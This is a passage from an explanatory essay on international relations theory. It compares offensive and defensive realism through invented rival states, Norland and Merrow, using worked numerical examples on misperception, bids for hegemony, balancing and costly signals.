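So far Norland has had to guess what Merrow will do. Governments also watch what their rivals have already done, and sometimes they misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a version of the game in which one state moves first and the other sees that move but occasionally mistakes restraint for arming.

A single misreading can make a state much more suspicious of its neighbor. Suppose Merrow thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Norland is greedy, and knows that it misreads restraint as arming 10 percent of the time. In 100 such cases, Norland would be greedy in 20, and Merrow would see it arming in all of them. Norland would hold back in the other 80, but Merrow would mistakenly see arming in 8 of those. So if Merrow sees what looks like arming, the chance that Norland is greedy is 20 out of 28, or about 71 percent. If Merrow's intelligence service improves and misreads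 restraint only 1 percent of the time, the same sighting puts the chance at about 96 percent. Better information therefore makes mistakes less frequent but more harmful when they happen.

What happens next depends on whether Norland knows about the mistake. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the two states play many rounds and take turns moving first. If both can see that Merrow has misread Norland, then Norland understands why Merrow is arming and keeps holding back until Merrow reads it correctly. Two security-seekers then eventually settle into peace. If only Merrow knows what it saw, Norland sees Merrow arming for no apparent reason and becomes suspicious. When the misreading comes in the first round and suspicion is high enough, at least one of them arms in every later round, and with slightly more suspicion both do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. They suggest that international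 organisations may do a great deal of good just by helping governments find out when they have misunderstood each other.

In a third version, each state remembers only its rival's latest move, much as a new generation of leaders may know that relations are bad without knowing how they got that way. The two sides then alternate between conflict and peace. After enough rounds, a government reasons that the conflict could easily have started by accident and is weak evidence about the rival, so it tries holding back again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902, lived fairly peacefully for four decades, and went back to war in the 1940s.

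Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who built some of the best-known formal models of the spiral, concluded that conflicts between two security-seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. That does not follow in the model with short memories. With the payoffs above, a 20 percent chance that a state is greedy and a 10 percent chance of misreading, the two states make a fresh start every 4 rounds, and at least one of them arms in about 23 percent of rounds, although both want only safety. If the chance of misreading falls to 1 percent, they wait 30 rounds for a fresh start, and at least one still arms in about 14 percent of rounds. As misreadings become rarer still, the figure levels off at about 13 percent.

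These results depend on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suppose that each government cares only about the current round. A more patient government might accept the danger of holding back for a round or two to find out whether its rival was frightened or greedy. They discuss leaders who do this, such as Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's mostly white rugby team in 1995 to show white South Africans that he wanted reconciliation. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal when an actor with other intentions would not be willing to take it.

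### Does the dilemma need a greedy state?

Randall Schweller, another American political scientist, raised a more basic objection to structural realism in "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias" (1996). He argued that if every state wants only to survive, no state has anything to fear. Likewise, nobody in a world that had never known crime would have any use for the idea of security. Schweller concluded that realists who begin with states that want only safety and end with arms races must have implicitly assumed that some state is greedy, and that greedy states explain the competition.

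He is right, or very nearly right, about the extreme case. If Norland and Merrow are both certain that neither is greedy, they have no reason to start arming. They could still both arm if each somehow expected the other to, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this can't happen when one state moves first, the other can usually see what it did, and mistrust is low. In that case, the first state holds back and the other follows.

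The usual reply is that governments are never certain of each other's motives, and the possibility that another state is greedy is enough to make them threaten it. Hobbes had already argued of individuals that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, we cannot tell them apart, so honest people have to suspect everybody. In the worked game, a 20 percent chance that Merrow was greedy made Norland arm once it added a modest allowance for fear, even though Merrow might have been peaceful.

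Baliga and Sjöström show that the chance can be much smaller. They consider states that gain an advantage by striking first and that differ in how much they dislike attacking. Suppose 2 percent of the governments that Norland might be facing are greedy and certain to attack. Even a 2 percent risk of being attacked will lead some nervous governments to strike first, which raises the share of attackers to, say, 5 percent. Somewhat calmer governments then attack too, and the share keeps rising until every government attacks, though all but the greedy ones would have preferred peace.

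The cascade requires every government to be willing to attack if it expects to be attacked. It also requires governments to vary widely enough in their reluctance for each group's fear to set off the next. Where these conditions fail, a 2 percent chance of greed may do little harm, so the reply to Schweller works better for some situations than for others. The reply also supports part of his argument, because it implies that anarchy makes peaceful states compete only if they also suspect one another.

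Jervis gives a reason why the suspicion is hard to remove. Even if inspectors could prove that Merrow's present government wants only to be left alone, Norland would still have to plan for later governments. A state that is satisfied today may see an opportunity in ten years. Merrow's leaders, however sincere, cannot bind their successors, who will inherit the weapons built for protection.

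## How does offensive realism get from survival to seeking hegemony?

Because Merrow's leaders cannot bind their successors, Norland can never know Merrow's future intentions. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that a great power in Norland's position needs more than an army level with its neighbour's. He argues that it does best to become so strong that no neighbour can threaten it, and that great powers usually try to. His argument does not assume that any of them is greedy.

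### The five assumptions

Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out the book's five assumptions before attacking three of them.

1. States live under anarchy.
2. Great powers always have some offensive capability, so they can hurt one another.
3. States "can never be sure about other states' intentions".
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers. A state survives if it keeps its territory and runs its own domestic affairs.
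5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings, think about how others will react, and consider the long term as well as the short term.

Glenn Snyder wrote in a 2002 review of the book that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with this list of assumptions. Yet Waltz thought a state could be safe with far less power than Mearsheimer recommends, so one of them must be adding an assumption or leaving one out.

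### Fear, self-help and power maximization

Mearsheimer derives three kinds of behaviour from the list, beginning with fear. Norland fears Merrow because Merrow has an army that could cross the border, Norland cannot be sure that it never will, and Norland wants to keep its independence more than anything else. Because Norland can count Merrow's tanks, it pays more attention to them than to Merrow's speeches.

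Norland must rely on self-help because it has no police to call. It may find allies, but in *War and International Politics* Mearsheimer (2025) describes most alliances as "temporary marriages of convenience", while granting that NATO has lasted a long time. He points out that in 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, and that within five years Japan had become the ally and China the adversary.

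Because Norland is afraid and rational, it seeks the position in which an attack on it would be least likely to succeed, which is that of the strongest state. It therefore tries to gain as large a share of power as possible, a strategy called power maximization. Gains at a rival's expense are especially attractive. If Norland and Merrow each have 100 units of capability and Norland builds 10 more, it leads by 110 to 100. If it instead seizes a border province that supplies 10 of Merrow's units, it leads by 110 to 90.

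Merrow reasons the same way, so two states that want only to survive end up looking for chances to weaken each other. Mearsheimer cites Herz's account of the security dilemma as a summary of his own view. Snyder thinks it fits only loosely, because Herz's states may be harmless. He sees a lot of security competition in Mearsheimer's world but not much of a dilemma, since the great powers really are planning to take things from one another when they can and are right to feel threatened.

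### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Mearsheimer needs all five assumptions together, and we can see what each contributes by imagining a world without it.

Without anarchy, Norland could rely on a higher authority for its defence, as California relies on the federal government. If Merrow had only fortresses and no offensive capability, Norland might distrust its intentions but would have little reason to fear it.

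Suppose instead that Norland knew its neighbours' present and future intentions. If it learned that all of them would always be peaceful, it would have nothing to fear. If it learned that Merrow would attack and that a third country, Sund, never would, it would still be afraid, but it could arm against Merrow and not worry as Sund grew rich. Without this knowledge, Norland has to treat every strong state as a possible enemy.

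A state that did not put survival first might give up its independence for something it valued more. In August 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, and that October the East German state ceased to exist. Its leaders had agreed to this, so they did not need an army to resist it.

If states were not rational, Norland could be terrified and still do nothing, or do something foolish. Mearsheimer's argument would then be advice about how states ought to behave, and we could not use it to predict what they do.

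### What the list leaves out

Nothing on the list concerns what a state ultimately wants or how it governs itself. Norland may want to spread its religion and Merrow may want to get rich, but neither can do so if it is conquered. Mearsheimer writes in his 2025 article that "you cannot prosper if you do not survive". In his theory, great powers do pursue other aims, but only when doing so does not conflict with their security.

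Mearsheimer sets aside regime type for a similar reason. He treats states as what Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, calls black boxes or billiard balls, whose domestic arrangements an observer may ignore. Merrow's voters might make it less likely to attack this year, but like its leaders, they cannot bind later governments. Mearsheimer therefore expects democracies and dictatorships to compete in much the same way. He tested the theory on six great powers, including Britain, the United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Snyder considered the two democracies the harder test, and thought the other four were about as aggressive as any states Mearsheimer could have chosen.

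Mearsheimer still holds this view. In an article published in the summer of 2026 and quoted in the magazine India's World, he wrote that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

### Why would a comfortable lead not be enough?

Waltz thought a state that had balanced its rivals could stop there, since it had an appropriate amount of power. Mearsheimer replies that nobody can say what amount is appropriate. A government would have to know how large a lead it would need to deter its neighbours both today and in twenty years.

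The second question is harder because leads do not last. Suppose Norland has 150 units of capability and grows by 2 percent a year, while Merrow has 100 and grows by 5 percent. Merrow catches up in 14 years, and by then it may have changed its government twice and its allies more often. Norland could try to estimate all this and keep a margin for error, but Mearsheimer thinks it would be safer to use its lead to "achieve hegemony now", so that no later shift in power can leave it exposed.

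Mearsheimer also thinks a state well ahead of its rivals has as much reason to expand as before and a better chance of succeeding. Snyder explains this in economic terms. Waltz thinks each addition to a state's power adds less safety than the one before, until further gains are not worth pursuing, whereas Mearsheimer thinks further gains become easier to make or more valuable as the state grows. Only a hegemon can stop, because it is the only great power in its system.

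### Why does hegemony stop at the water's edge?

Taken literally, this reasoning should lead a state to try to dominate the world. Mearsheimer thinks world domination is practically impossible unless a state gains such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. He calls the main obstacle the "stopping power of water." States need armies to win and hold territory, but armies have great difficulty crossing a sea to land on a defended shore. In 1940 the German army overran France in six weeks, but it never crossed the English Channel, which is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point.

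The practical goal is therefore regional hegemony. Mearsheimer says only the United States has achieved it in modern times, by dominating the Western Hemisphere from about 1900. A regional hegemon still worries about any state that dominates another region, because that state has no rivals at home to keep it busy and can interfere elsewhere. The hegemon therefore wants every other region to contain at least two great powers that have to watch each other.

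Snyder was not sure that water limits expansion as much as Mearsheimer claims. Mearsheimer uses it to explain why the United States did not expand into Europe or Asia around 1900, although it had the means, and why Britain did not try to dominate the Continent in the nineteenth century. But Japan landed large armies on the Asian mainland, which Mearsheimer explains by the weakness of its opponents there, Russia and China. Snyder wondered whether this meant that strong opponents, rather than water, stop armies, or that some states are not interested in expanding.

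### Calculating and waiting

In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers expand only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs and risks, and otherwise they wait for "a more propitious moment". He argues that Germany held back between 1871 and 1900 because further expansion would have started a war with other great powers that it would have lost. By 1903 Germany was the wealthiest state in Europe and had the strongest army, and its policy became more aggressive.

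Snyder found it hard to believe that Germany was secretly planning conquest all that time. He also warned that no behaviour could count against the theory if states that expand are maximizing power and states that don't are biding their time. Evidence from inside governments could answer this objection. If Germany's leaders before 1900 had passed up easy and safe opportunities to expand, or had never looked for any, then they were not biding their time.

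Slenzok, drawing on the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, argues that even if being a hegemon may be the safest position for a state, it does not follow that trying to become one is safe. A bid for hegemony frightens other states, which may combine to defeat it, so a state has to calculate whether the attempt is worth the risk. Defensive realists emphasize how often such bids have been defeated this way.

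### An invented bid for hegemony

How much a state gains from hegemony depends on the risks it faces. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Norland has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any given year. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If becoming a hegemon cut the annual risk to 0.5 percent, that chance would rise to about 78 percent, so hegemony would be worth having.

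Now suppose a bid for hegemony succeeds or fails at once, and that failure is fatal. If the chance of success is q, Norland's chance of surviving the 50 years is q × 78 percent. This is better than its 60 percent chance without a bid only if q is above about 78 percent. (The two 78s match by coincidence.) If Norland would still have a 40 percent chance of surviving after a failed bid, it should bid when q × 78 + (1 − q) × 40 is more than 60, or when q is above about 54 percent.

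The same arithmetic shows why a power maximizer might wait. Suppose a failed bid for hegemony is fatal, and Norland has a 40 percent chance of success today but expects a 95 percent chance in ten years. If it bids today, its chance of surviving the 50 years is about 31 percent. If it waits, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting the ten years, a 95 percent chance of then succeeding, and an 82 percent chance of surviving the remaining 40 years as a hegemon. Its overall chance of survival is then about 70 percent, higher than if it bids today or never bids.

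Other equally invented figures give very different advice. In this table, failure is always fatal.

| Yearly risk without a bid | Yearly risk as hegemon | Years the government plans for | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 50 | 78% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50 | 95% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 50 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 200 | 37% |

All five of Mearsheimer's assumptions can hold in every row, because they do not specify how dangerous the world is, how much safer a hegemon would be, how bad it is to fail, or how far ahead a government looks. A state in a fairly safe world should almost never bid for hegemony, while one in a very dangerous world should bid even when it is more likely to fail than succeed. To conclude that great powers in general do best to seek hegemony, Mearsheimer has to show from history that the real world resembles the rows with low thresholds.

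### Planning for what could happen

He would not need the numbers if states had to plan for the worst however unlikely it was. Stephen Brooks, in "Dueling Realisms" (1997), saw a basic division among realists over whether states plan this way. He argued that neorealists think the possibility of an attack is enough to drive a state's behaviour, while those he called postclassical realists think states consider how probable an attack is and what they would give up by preparing for it. In the game in the previous section, Norland held back if it put the chance of Merrow arming at one third or less. If Norland planned for whatever was possible, it would arm even if the chance were one in a million.

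In a passage that Slenzok quotes, Mearsheimer writes that states "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". The political scientist Shiping Tang regards this as a hidden sixth assumption, and he seems to be right, because a state can be uncertain about a rival's intentions without assuming the worst. Slenzok gives the example of Canadians, who cannot be certain that the United States will not invade but reasonably believe that it won't any time soon. He also thinks the worst-case rule conflicts with the assumption of rationality, because Mearsheimer's rational states consider one another's preferences, which they could not do if they knew nothing about those preferences.

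In his 2025 article, Mearsheimer accepts that war between great powers is unlikely, especially between those that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But he says the consequences would be so terrible that even a small chance of war keeps people deeply worried about their survival. This is reasonable. In the invented example, a risk of only 1 percent a year gives Norland roughly a 40 percent chance of destruction within 50 years.

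The severity of a possible disaster does not justify ignoring its probability, though. If a small chance of disaster is worth worrying about because the disaster would be so great, a smaller chance is worth worrying about less, so Norland still has to estimate probabilities. If Norland plans for the worst when it considers Merrow, it should do the same when it considers a bid for hegemony. The worst outcome in both cases is its own destruction, so Norland cannot use the worst-case rule to decide whether to make the bid.

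### Does survival outrank everything else?

Slenzok mainly disputes the assumption that survival comes first. He agrees that a state usually has to survive to get anything else it wants. But he compares security to health, which people need for almost everything they do, yet do not sacrifice everything else to protect. A government that is already fairly safe can weigh more security against other things, as the island with the illegal fishing did when it stopped at two patrol boats. He thinks the leaders of a strong regional power such as Turkey may well be content with their position, although a small country that depends wholly on its allies would want more.

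Snyder had made a similar diagnosis in 2002. He thought Mearsheimer's conclusion depended on an unstated assumption that great powers value security much more than Waltz's states do. This would explain how Mearsheimer and Waltz could start from the same stated assumptions and disagree. Snyder found it ironic that two theorists of international structure differed over how much security states want, which is a matter internal to states.

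Slenzok goes further and says Mearsheimer needs states to place an absolute value on security. That may be too strong. In the 2025 article, survival concerns "almost always" prevail over prosperity when the two conflict, which allows exceptions, and a state that weighs the downsides of expansion is not seeking safety regardless of what it must give up. But even "almost always" is a claim about how governments actually choose, and it does not follow from the fact that survival is useful for other goals.

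Another problem is that Mearsheimer defines survival broadly. In 2025 he says that it obviously means not ending up like Nazi Germany or Imperial Japan in 1945, but he considers this too narrow to explain how states behave, so he includes keeping all of a state's territory and control of its own politics. The claim that survival is needed for every other goal is plausible only in the narrow sense. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and went on to build a large empire overseas. Giving up independence can even serve a population's other goals, as many East Germans expected in 1990. Slenzok suggests that North Koreans would benefit if the South annexed their state, and he cites James Fearon's observation that companies often agree to mergers because they are profitable.

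In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato answer the point about mergers by arguing that a company exists to make money for its owners, but "political entities exist in order to exist". They argue that people are social animals who need a group to protect them, so merging is not an option for a state. This makes survival a final goal, whereas the original argument treated it as an instrumental goal that a state would have whatever else it wanted. Whether a population has this final goal depends on how strongly it is attached to its nation. Slenzok considers this a surprisingly idealistic foundation for a realist theory.

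Slenzok also doubts that leaders see their own fate as tied to their country's. Alexander Lukashenko, who rules Belarus, depends on Russian support to stay in power, so less independence for Belarus may mean more security for him. Of the leaders who took their countries into the First World War, he says, only Tsar Nicholas II lost his life, and he was killed by revolutionaries. Elected leaders may also plan only as far as the next election. In the table above, a government that looks 50 years ahead needs a 78 percent chance of success before it bids for hegemony, while one that looks 5 years ahead needs 98 percent.

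### Could competition select for states that seek security?

Comparing states with firms let Waltz avoid claims about what leaders want. If competition punishes states that neglect their security, the states that prosper will be those whose policies promote security, whether or not anyone planned this, and other states will copy them. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to economists of the early 1950s who doubted that managers calculated how to maximize profits. One of them, Stephen Enke, pointed out that we do not credit flies inside a warm house on a cold night with unusual foresight, since equally clever flies are dying outside.

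If this argument works, realists need not assume either that states put survival first or that they are rational. It also makes cases like the Melians' defiance of Athens easier to explain. That defiance is an anomaly for a theory in which states rationally seek survival, but Waltz would expect only that states that act this way suffer for it.

Rendall objects that this kind of selection needs a high death rate, and states rarely die. Conquest has become especially rare since 1945, and countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive. Even in earlier centuries, Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of the competition among great powers and outlived stronger states that stayed in it. States have tended to die in waves around large wars, and geography often decided which states died. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden, which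 escaped German occupation in the Second World War, had really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway.

Waltz anticipated part of this. He granted that few states disappear, but said the fittest are more likely to rise to the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply with an unwelcome consequence. What makes a state a great power may not be what keeps it safe. Napoleon and Bismarck did not maximize their countries' chances of survival, but each made his country the dominant power in Europe for a time. Competition for the top positions therefore favours states that act as if they wanted as much influence as possible. Their leaders need not want influence for its own sake, and may sincerely believe they are fighting for God or civilization.

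On Rendall's account, great powers would do much of what Mearsheimer expects, but seldom to make themselves safer. He thinks this difference matters because describing conquest as a search for security gives imperialism a legitimacy it does not deserve. He calls it preposterous to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany safer.

Rendall's argument from death rates is stronger than his claim about influence. Selection works best on large populations over many generations, but there have seldom been more than eight great powers at a time. With so few, it is hard to tell which traits helped a state rise to the top and which were incidental.

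Slenzok raises a doubt that affects both versions. He argues that no one can say what selection favours without knowing what is being selected, and it took biologists years of separate work to settle on the gene. States compete with one another, but so do the politicians inside them. Rendall includes this domestic competition in his own theory. Voters in liberal states care a great deal about their safety and tend to remove leaders who gamble with it, so he expects democracies to become less expansionist over time. If he is right, a state's regime type does affect how much power it seeks.

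## Why do defensive realists think restraint is safer?

Defensive realists argue that a state that wants only safety should usually stop well short of the top, because past a certain point more power puts it in more danger. They start from Waltz, who argued in *Theory of International Politics* that states care more about keeping their place in the system than about maximizing their power. Rendall thinks the states that rise to the top are often not the ones that stay safe.

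In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz argued that a state that is too weak may tempt others to attack it, while one that is too strong may lead others to arm and join forces against it. He therefore thought a state could have too much power. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Mearsheimer reads Waltz as saying that states still aim to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because a modest lead gives them the best chance of survival, though not a guarantee. Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about whether a state with that lead should stop seeking more power.

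Defensive realists give three main reasons for restraint. Other states resist expansion, attackers usually have a harder job than defenders, and governments can at least partly show one another that they mean no harm.

### Other states push back

Waltz expected states to balance wherever they live under anarchy and want to survive, either by building up their own strength or by finding allies. To explain why states would ally with the weaker side, he contrasted them with politicians choosing a party leader. Once one candidate looks certain to win, his rivals' supporters switch to him, which political scientists call bandwagoning. They hope for jobs, and his victory does not endanger them. States have more to fear from a winner, who may turn on them next, so Waltz expected them to join the weaker side if they were free to choose.

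Suppose Norland and Merrow each have 100 units of capability, and Sund, with 60, is neutral. Norland seizes a province that supplies 20 of Merrow's units, and now leads 120 to 80. But if Sund is alarmed and allies with Merrow, Norland faces 140, and its share of the total capability in a war with Merrow falls from half to about 46 percent.

Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz, tested whether states in Sund's position behave this way. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he examined why governments joined 36 alliances involving Middle Eastern states between 1955 and 1979. He found that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned, and that the bandwagoners were mostly weak or isolated.

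Walt also concluded that states balance against threats, not just power. A state seems more threatening if it is strong or nearby, has forces suited to attack, or appears to have aggressive intentions. This explains why Western Europe allied with the United States during the Cold War, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. Soviet armies were in Germany, and the American mainland was an ocean away. On this account, conquest alarms other states because it makes the conqueror stronger and shows that it is willing to attack.

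Walt's evidence comes from one region over 25 years, when two superpowers were competing to arm any state that would take their side. Schweller objected in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994) that Walt had looked only at how states respond to threats, and so had missed those that join the stronger side for gain. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when Germany had nearly defeated France and there seemed to be spoils to share.

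A recent case fits Walt's account better than Waltz's. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, although the Soviet Union was far stronger than Russia is today. They applied to join within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They had changed their minds about what Russia might do, though Russia had not suddenly become stronger. In *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)*, on the history blog ACOUP, Bret Devereaux doubts that Russia is maximizing power by using up its army to capture ruined farmland. He thinks the war seems to have weakened Russia.

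### Conquest is harder than it looks

In 1914 the armies overestimated how easy it would be to attack. Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that modern governments had often made this mistake, starting or provoking wars because they believed it was easy to conquer a great power when it seldom was. By his count, unprovoked attackers had overrun modern great powers only twice, while six times the victim had provoked the states that overran it. He thought Napoleonic France, Austria-Hungary, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan had all brought disaster on themselves in this way.

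Mearsheimer thinks attackers succeed more often than defensive realists claim. He cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the state that started the war won 39, or about 60 percent. This count and Van Evera's may both be right, because most of those 63 wars were not attempts to overrun a great power. A state can beat a small neighbour and alarm a large one by doing so. Van Evera's count covers only eight events, and historians still argue about who provoked whom in several of them.

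The argument is stronger for states with nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack. Suppose Merrow has 200 warheads and Norland could destroy 90 percent of them by striking first. Merrow would still have 20, enough to destroy Norland's 20 largest cities. If Norland spent heavily on new missiles that could destroy 95 percent, Merrow would still have 10. Norland would be no more willing to attack, so the new missiles would have made it very little safer.

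### A signal that costs something

Charles Glaser, in "Realists as Optimists" (1994/95), argued that self-help can give states reason to cooperate. If Norland enters an arms race with Merrow, it may lose, and even if it wins, a frightened Merrow may be more dangerous than before. If these risks are greater than the risk that Merrow will cheat on an arms agreement, Norland should prefer the agreement even if it cares only about its own safety. Glaser thought a state could also make its rival less afraid by accepting arms control, choosing weapons that are mainly useful for defense, or keeping its forces smaller than it could afford.

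Restraint reassures a rival only if a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate it. Suppose a river separates Merrow from Norland, and Merrow considers scrapping the mobile bridges that could carry its tanks across while Norland's inspectors watch. A security-seeking Merrow would lose only the chance to counterattack across the river, a loss of 1. A greedy Merrow would lose its invasion route, a loss of 3. Either would gain 2 from being trusted, since Norland would then stop arming against it, so only a security-seeking Merrow would scrap the bridges.

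If Merrow scraps the bridges, it gains 1 overall if it is a security-seeker and loses 1 if it is greedy, so only a security-seeker will scrap them. Norland can therefore infer Merrow's motives from the missing bridges, without relying on what Merrow's ambassador says.

The signal works because the value of trust lies between the two costs. If any of these numbers changed enough that it no longer did, Norland would learn nothing from what Merrow does.

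| Situation | Cost to a security-seeker | Cost to a greedy state | Value of trust | Who scraps the bridges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 3 | 2 | Only the security-seeker |
| Norland offers a generous trade deal to states it trusts | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Norland will go on arming almost as fast whatever Merrow does | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Merrow also needs the bridges to defend itself against Sund | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | Neither |
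| Merrow can secretly build new bridges in a month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Both |

If Merrow needs the bridges against Sund, it will keep them even if it is peaceful, so Norland would be wrong to take this as proof of greed. If Norland makes its trust too valuable, even a greedy Merrow will give up the bridges to look peaceful.

Real governments would not know these numbers exactly, but an imperfect signal can still help. Suppose, as before, that Norland puts the chance that Merrow is greedy at 20 percent. It also thinks that 80 percent of security-seekers would scrap the bridges, but only 10 percent of greedy states would. In 100 such cases, 64 security-seekers and 2 greedy states scrap their bridges. So if Merrow scraps them, the chance that it is greedy drops to 2 in 66, or about 3 percent. If Merrow keeps them, the chance rises to 18 in 34, or about 53 percent.

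This would change Norland's decision in the arming game. At 20 percent, Norland armed if it thought the chance that a security-seeking Merrow would arm out of fear was above one in six. At 3 percent, that threshold rises to nearly one in three. At 53 percent, Norland arms however small it thinks that chance is.

The closest historical example is probably Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988. He announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The withdrawals included units equipped to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union would have badly needed those units to invade Western Europe, but could manage without them if it only feared an invasion.

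Kydd, who later analysed the end of the Cold War in these terms, made the general argument in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (1997). He thought a government's motives also show in its ideology and in how it treats its own minorities and its weaker neighbours, who cannot force it to behave well. He concluded that a state that only wants security will generally find a way to show this, because it wants others to know. If so, most wars should involve at least one greedy state.

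In a review of Glaser's later book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Mearsheimer objected that the theory is normative and not explanatory. It is about what states ought to do, and governments may do something else. That is fair, but Mearsheimer's own theory has a similar problem. He holds that great powers do best to maximize power and also that they usually try to, and the first claim could be true without the second.

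### Can anyone read a government's intentions?

Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that great powers will go on competing because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Intentions belong to a few leaders, who can hide or change them. Actions also have more than one explanation. Merrow may have scrapped its bridges because it is peaceful, is short of money, or wants Norland to relax. A sacrifice large enough to rule out the other explanations might leave Merrow open to attack, so even a peaceful government may not dare to make it.

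He applied the argument to the present in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Neither country can be confident that the other is peaceful, so he expects both to strengthen their forces and alliances. Each will respond to the other, which may lead to arms races, crises and possibly war.

In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato tested the argument on five hard cases, pairs of great powers that other scholars describe as having trusted each other. They were Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, France and Germany in the 1920s, Japan and the United States in the 1920s, and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. He concluded that in every case the two governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

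The cases were well chosen, because trust should be easiest to find there. But the result depends on how much doubt counts as mistrust. Nearly every foreign ministry contains someone who warns against relying on a neighbour, and a historian can quote that person without showing that the government acted on the warning. In 1905 and 1906 Britain withdrew its garrisons from Halifax and Esquimalt, which left Canada even more exposed to the United States. A sceptic can reply that Britain needed its troops and ships elsewhere and could not have won a war in North America anyway. The withdrawal is consistent with both trust and necessity, which is partly Rosato's point.

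Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* One answer to him follows from the example of the bridges. Norland never became certain about Merrow, but its estimate fell from 20 percent to 3 percent, which was enough to change what it should do. Even if governments seldom reach certainty, as Rosato says, what they learn can still affect how much they need to arm.

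His point that intentions change is harder to answer. Merrow's next government may be greedy, and nothing the present one does can prove otherwise. But the next government would have to build new bridges. If that takes three years and Norland can prepare its defenses in two, Norland can safely wait and watch. Scrapping the bridges therefore makes Norland safer even if Norland learns nothing from it about Merrow's future leaders. This reasoning fails for weapons that a state can build quickly or in secret.

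### Were the German and Japanese bids reasonable?

Germany twice tried to dominate Europe between 1914 and 1945, and Japan tried to dominate East Asia. By the end of 1945 both were under foreign occupation. Defensive realists regard these cases as the clearest evidence that expansion backfires. Mearsheimer accepts that the attempts failed but argues that they were reasonable gambles.

Mearsheimer argues that Germany took a calculated risk in 1914. France, Russia and Britain were aligned against it, Russia was growing stronger, and war offered a chance to escape this position and dominate Europe. Hitler later tried to avoid a long war on two fronts by defeating his enemies one at a time, which worked very well until he attacked the Soviet Union. Japan's leaders, cut off from American oil in 1941, took a desperate gamble because they thought the alternatives were worse. Mearsheimer also argues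 that threatened states often leave the fighting to one another, which he calls buck-passing. Britain, France and the Soviet Union did this in the 1930s, so Hitler had some reason to expect to deal with them separately.

Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder, who reviewed Mearsheimer's book) blames domestic politics for overexpansion. In *Myths of Empire* (1991) he compares Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why some great powers expanded until their rivals united against them while others pulled back. He argues that expansion often benefits a few groups a great deal and harms everyone else a little. Where such groups dominate a government, each supports the others' projects in return for support for its own.

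Before 1914, for example, German landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain. The army wanted a plan for a quick attack on France. Together these policies made enemies of all three countries, which hardly anyone had intended. In Japan the army wanted to prepare for war on the Asian mainland and the navy wanted to advance south, and in 1936 the government endorsed both.

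Snyder thinks these groups justified their projects with myths, such as the idea that rivals would back down if threatened or that the country could be safe only by expanding. After enough repetition, many leaders came to believe the myths. He thinks Britain and the United States overexpanded less because more people with different interests had a say. He thinks the Soviet Union also overexpanded less, because its leadership was unified enough to restrain particular groups.

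If the gambles were reasonable, well-informed people at the time should have thought they might succeed. The evidence is mixed. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told Roosevelt that his advisers expected the campaign to take between one and three months, so informed people outside Germany also expected a quick victory. But in August 1941 a group of young officials and officers at a Japanese government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo, then war minister, dismissed the exercise on the grounds that real wars do not go according to plan.

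Five countries are too few to settle the matter. Britain and the United States differed from Germany and Japan in their domestic politics, but they were also richer and had safer borders, so mistakes were less dangerous to them. Mearsheimer's account also has a problem, because he defends the gambles partly by how close they came to success. In the invented bid for hegemony in the previous section, even a state with a reasonable chance of surviving failure needed about a 54 percent chance of success to justify the attempt. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called his policy a leap in the dark.

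### Does conquest pay?

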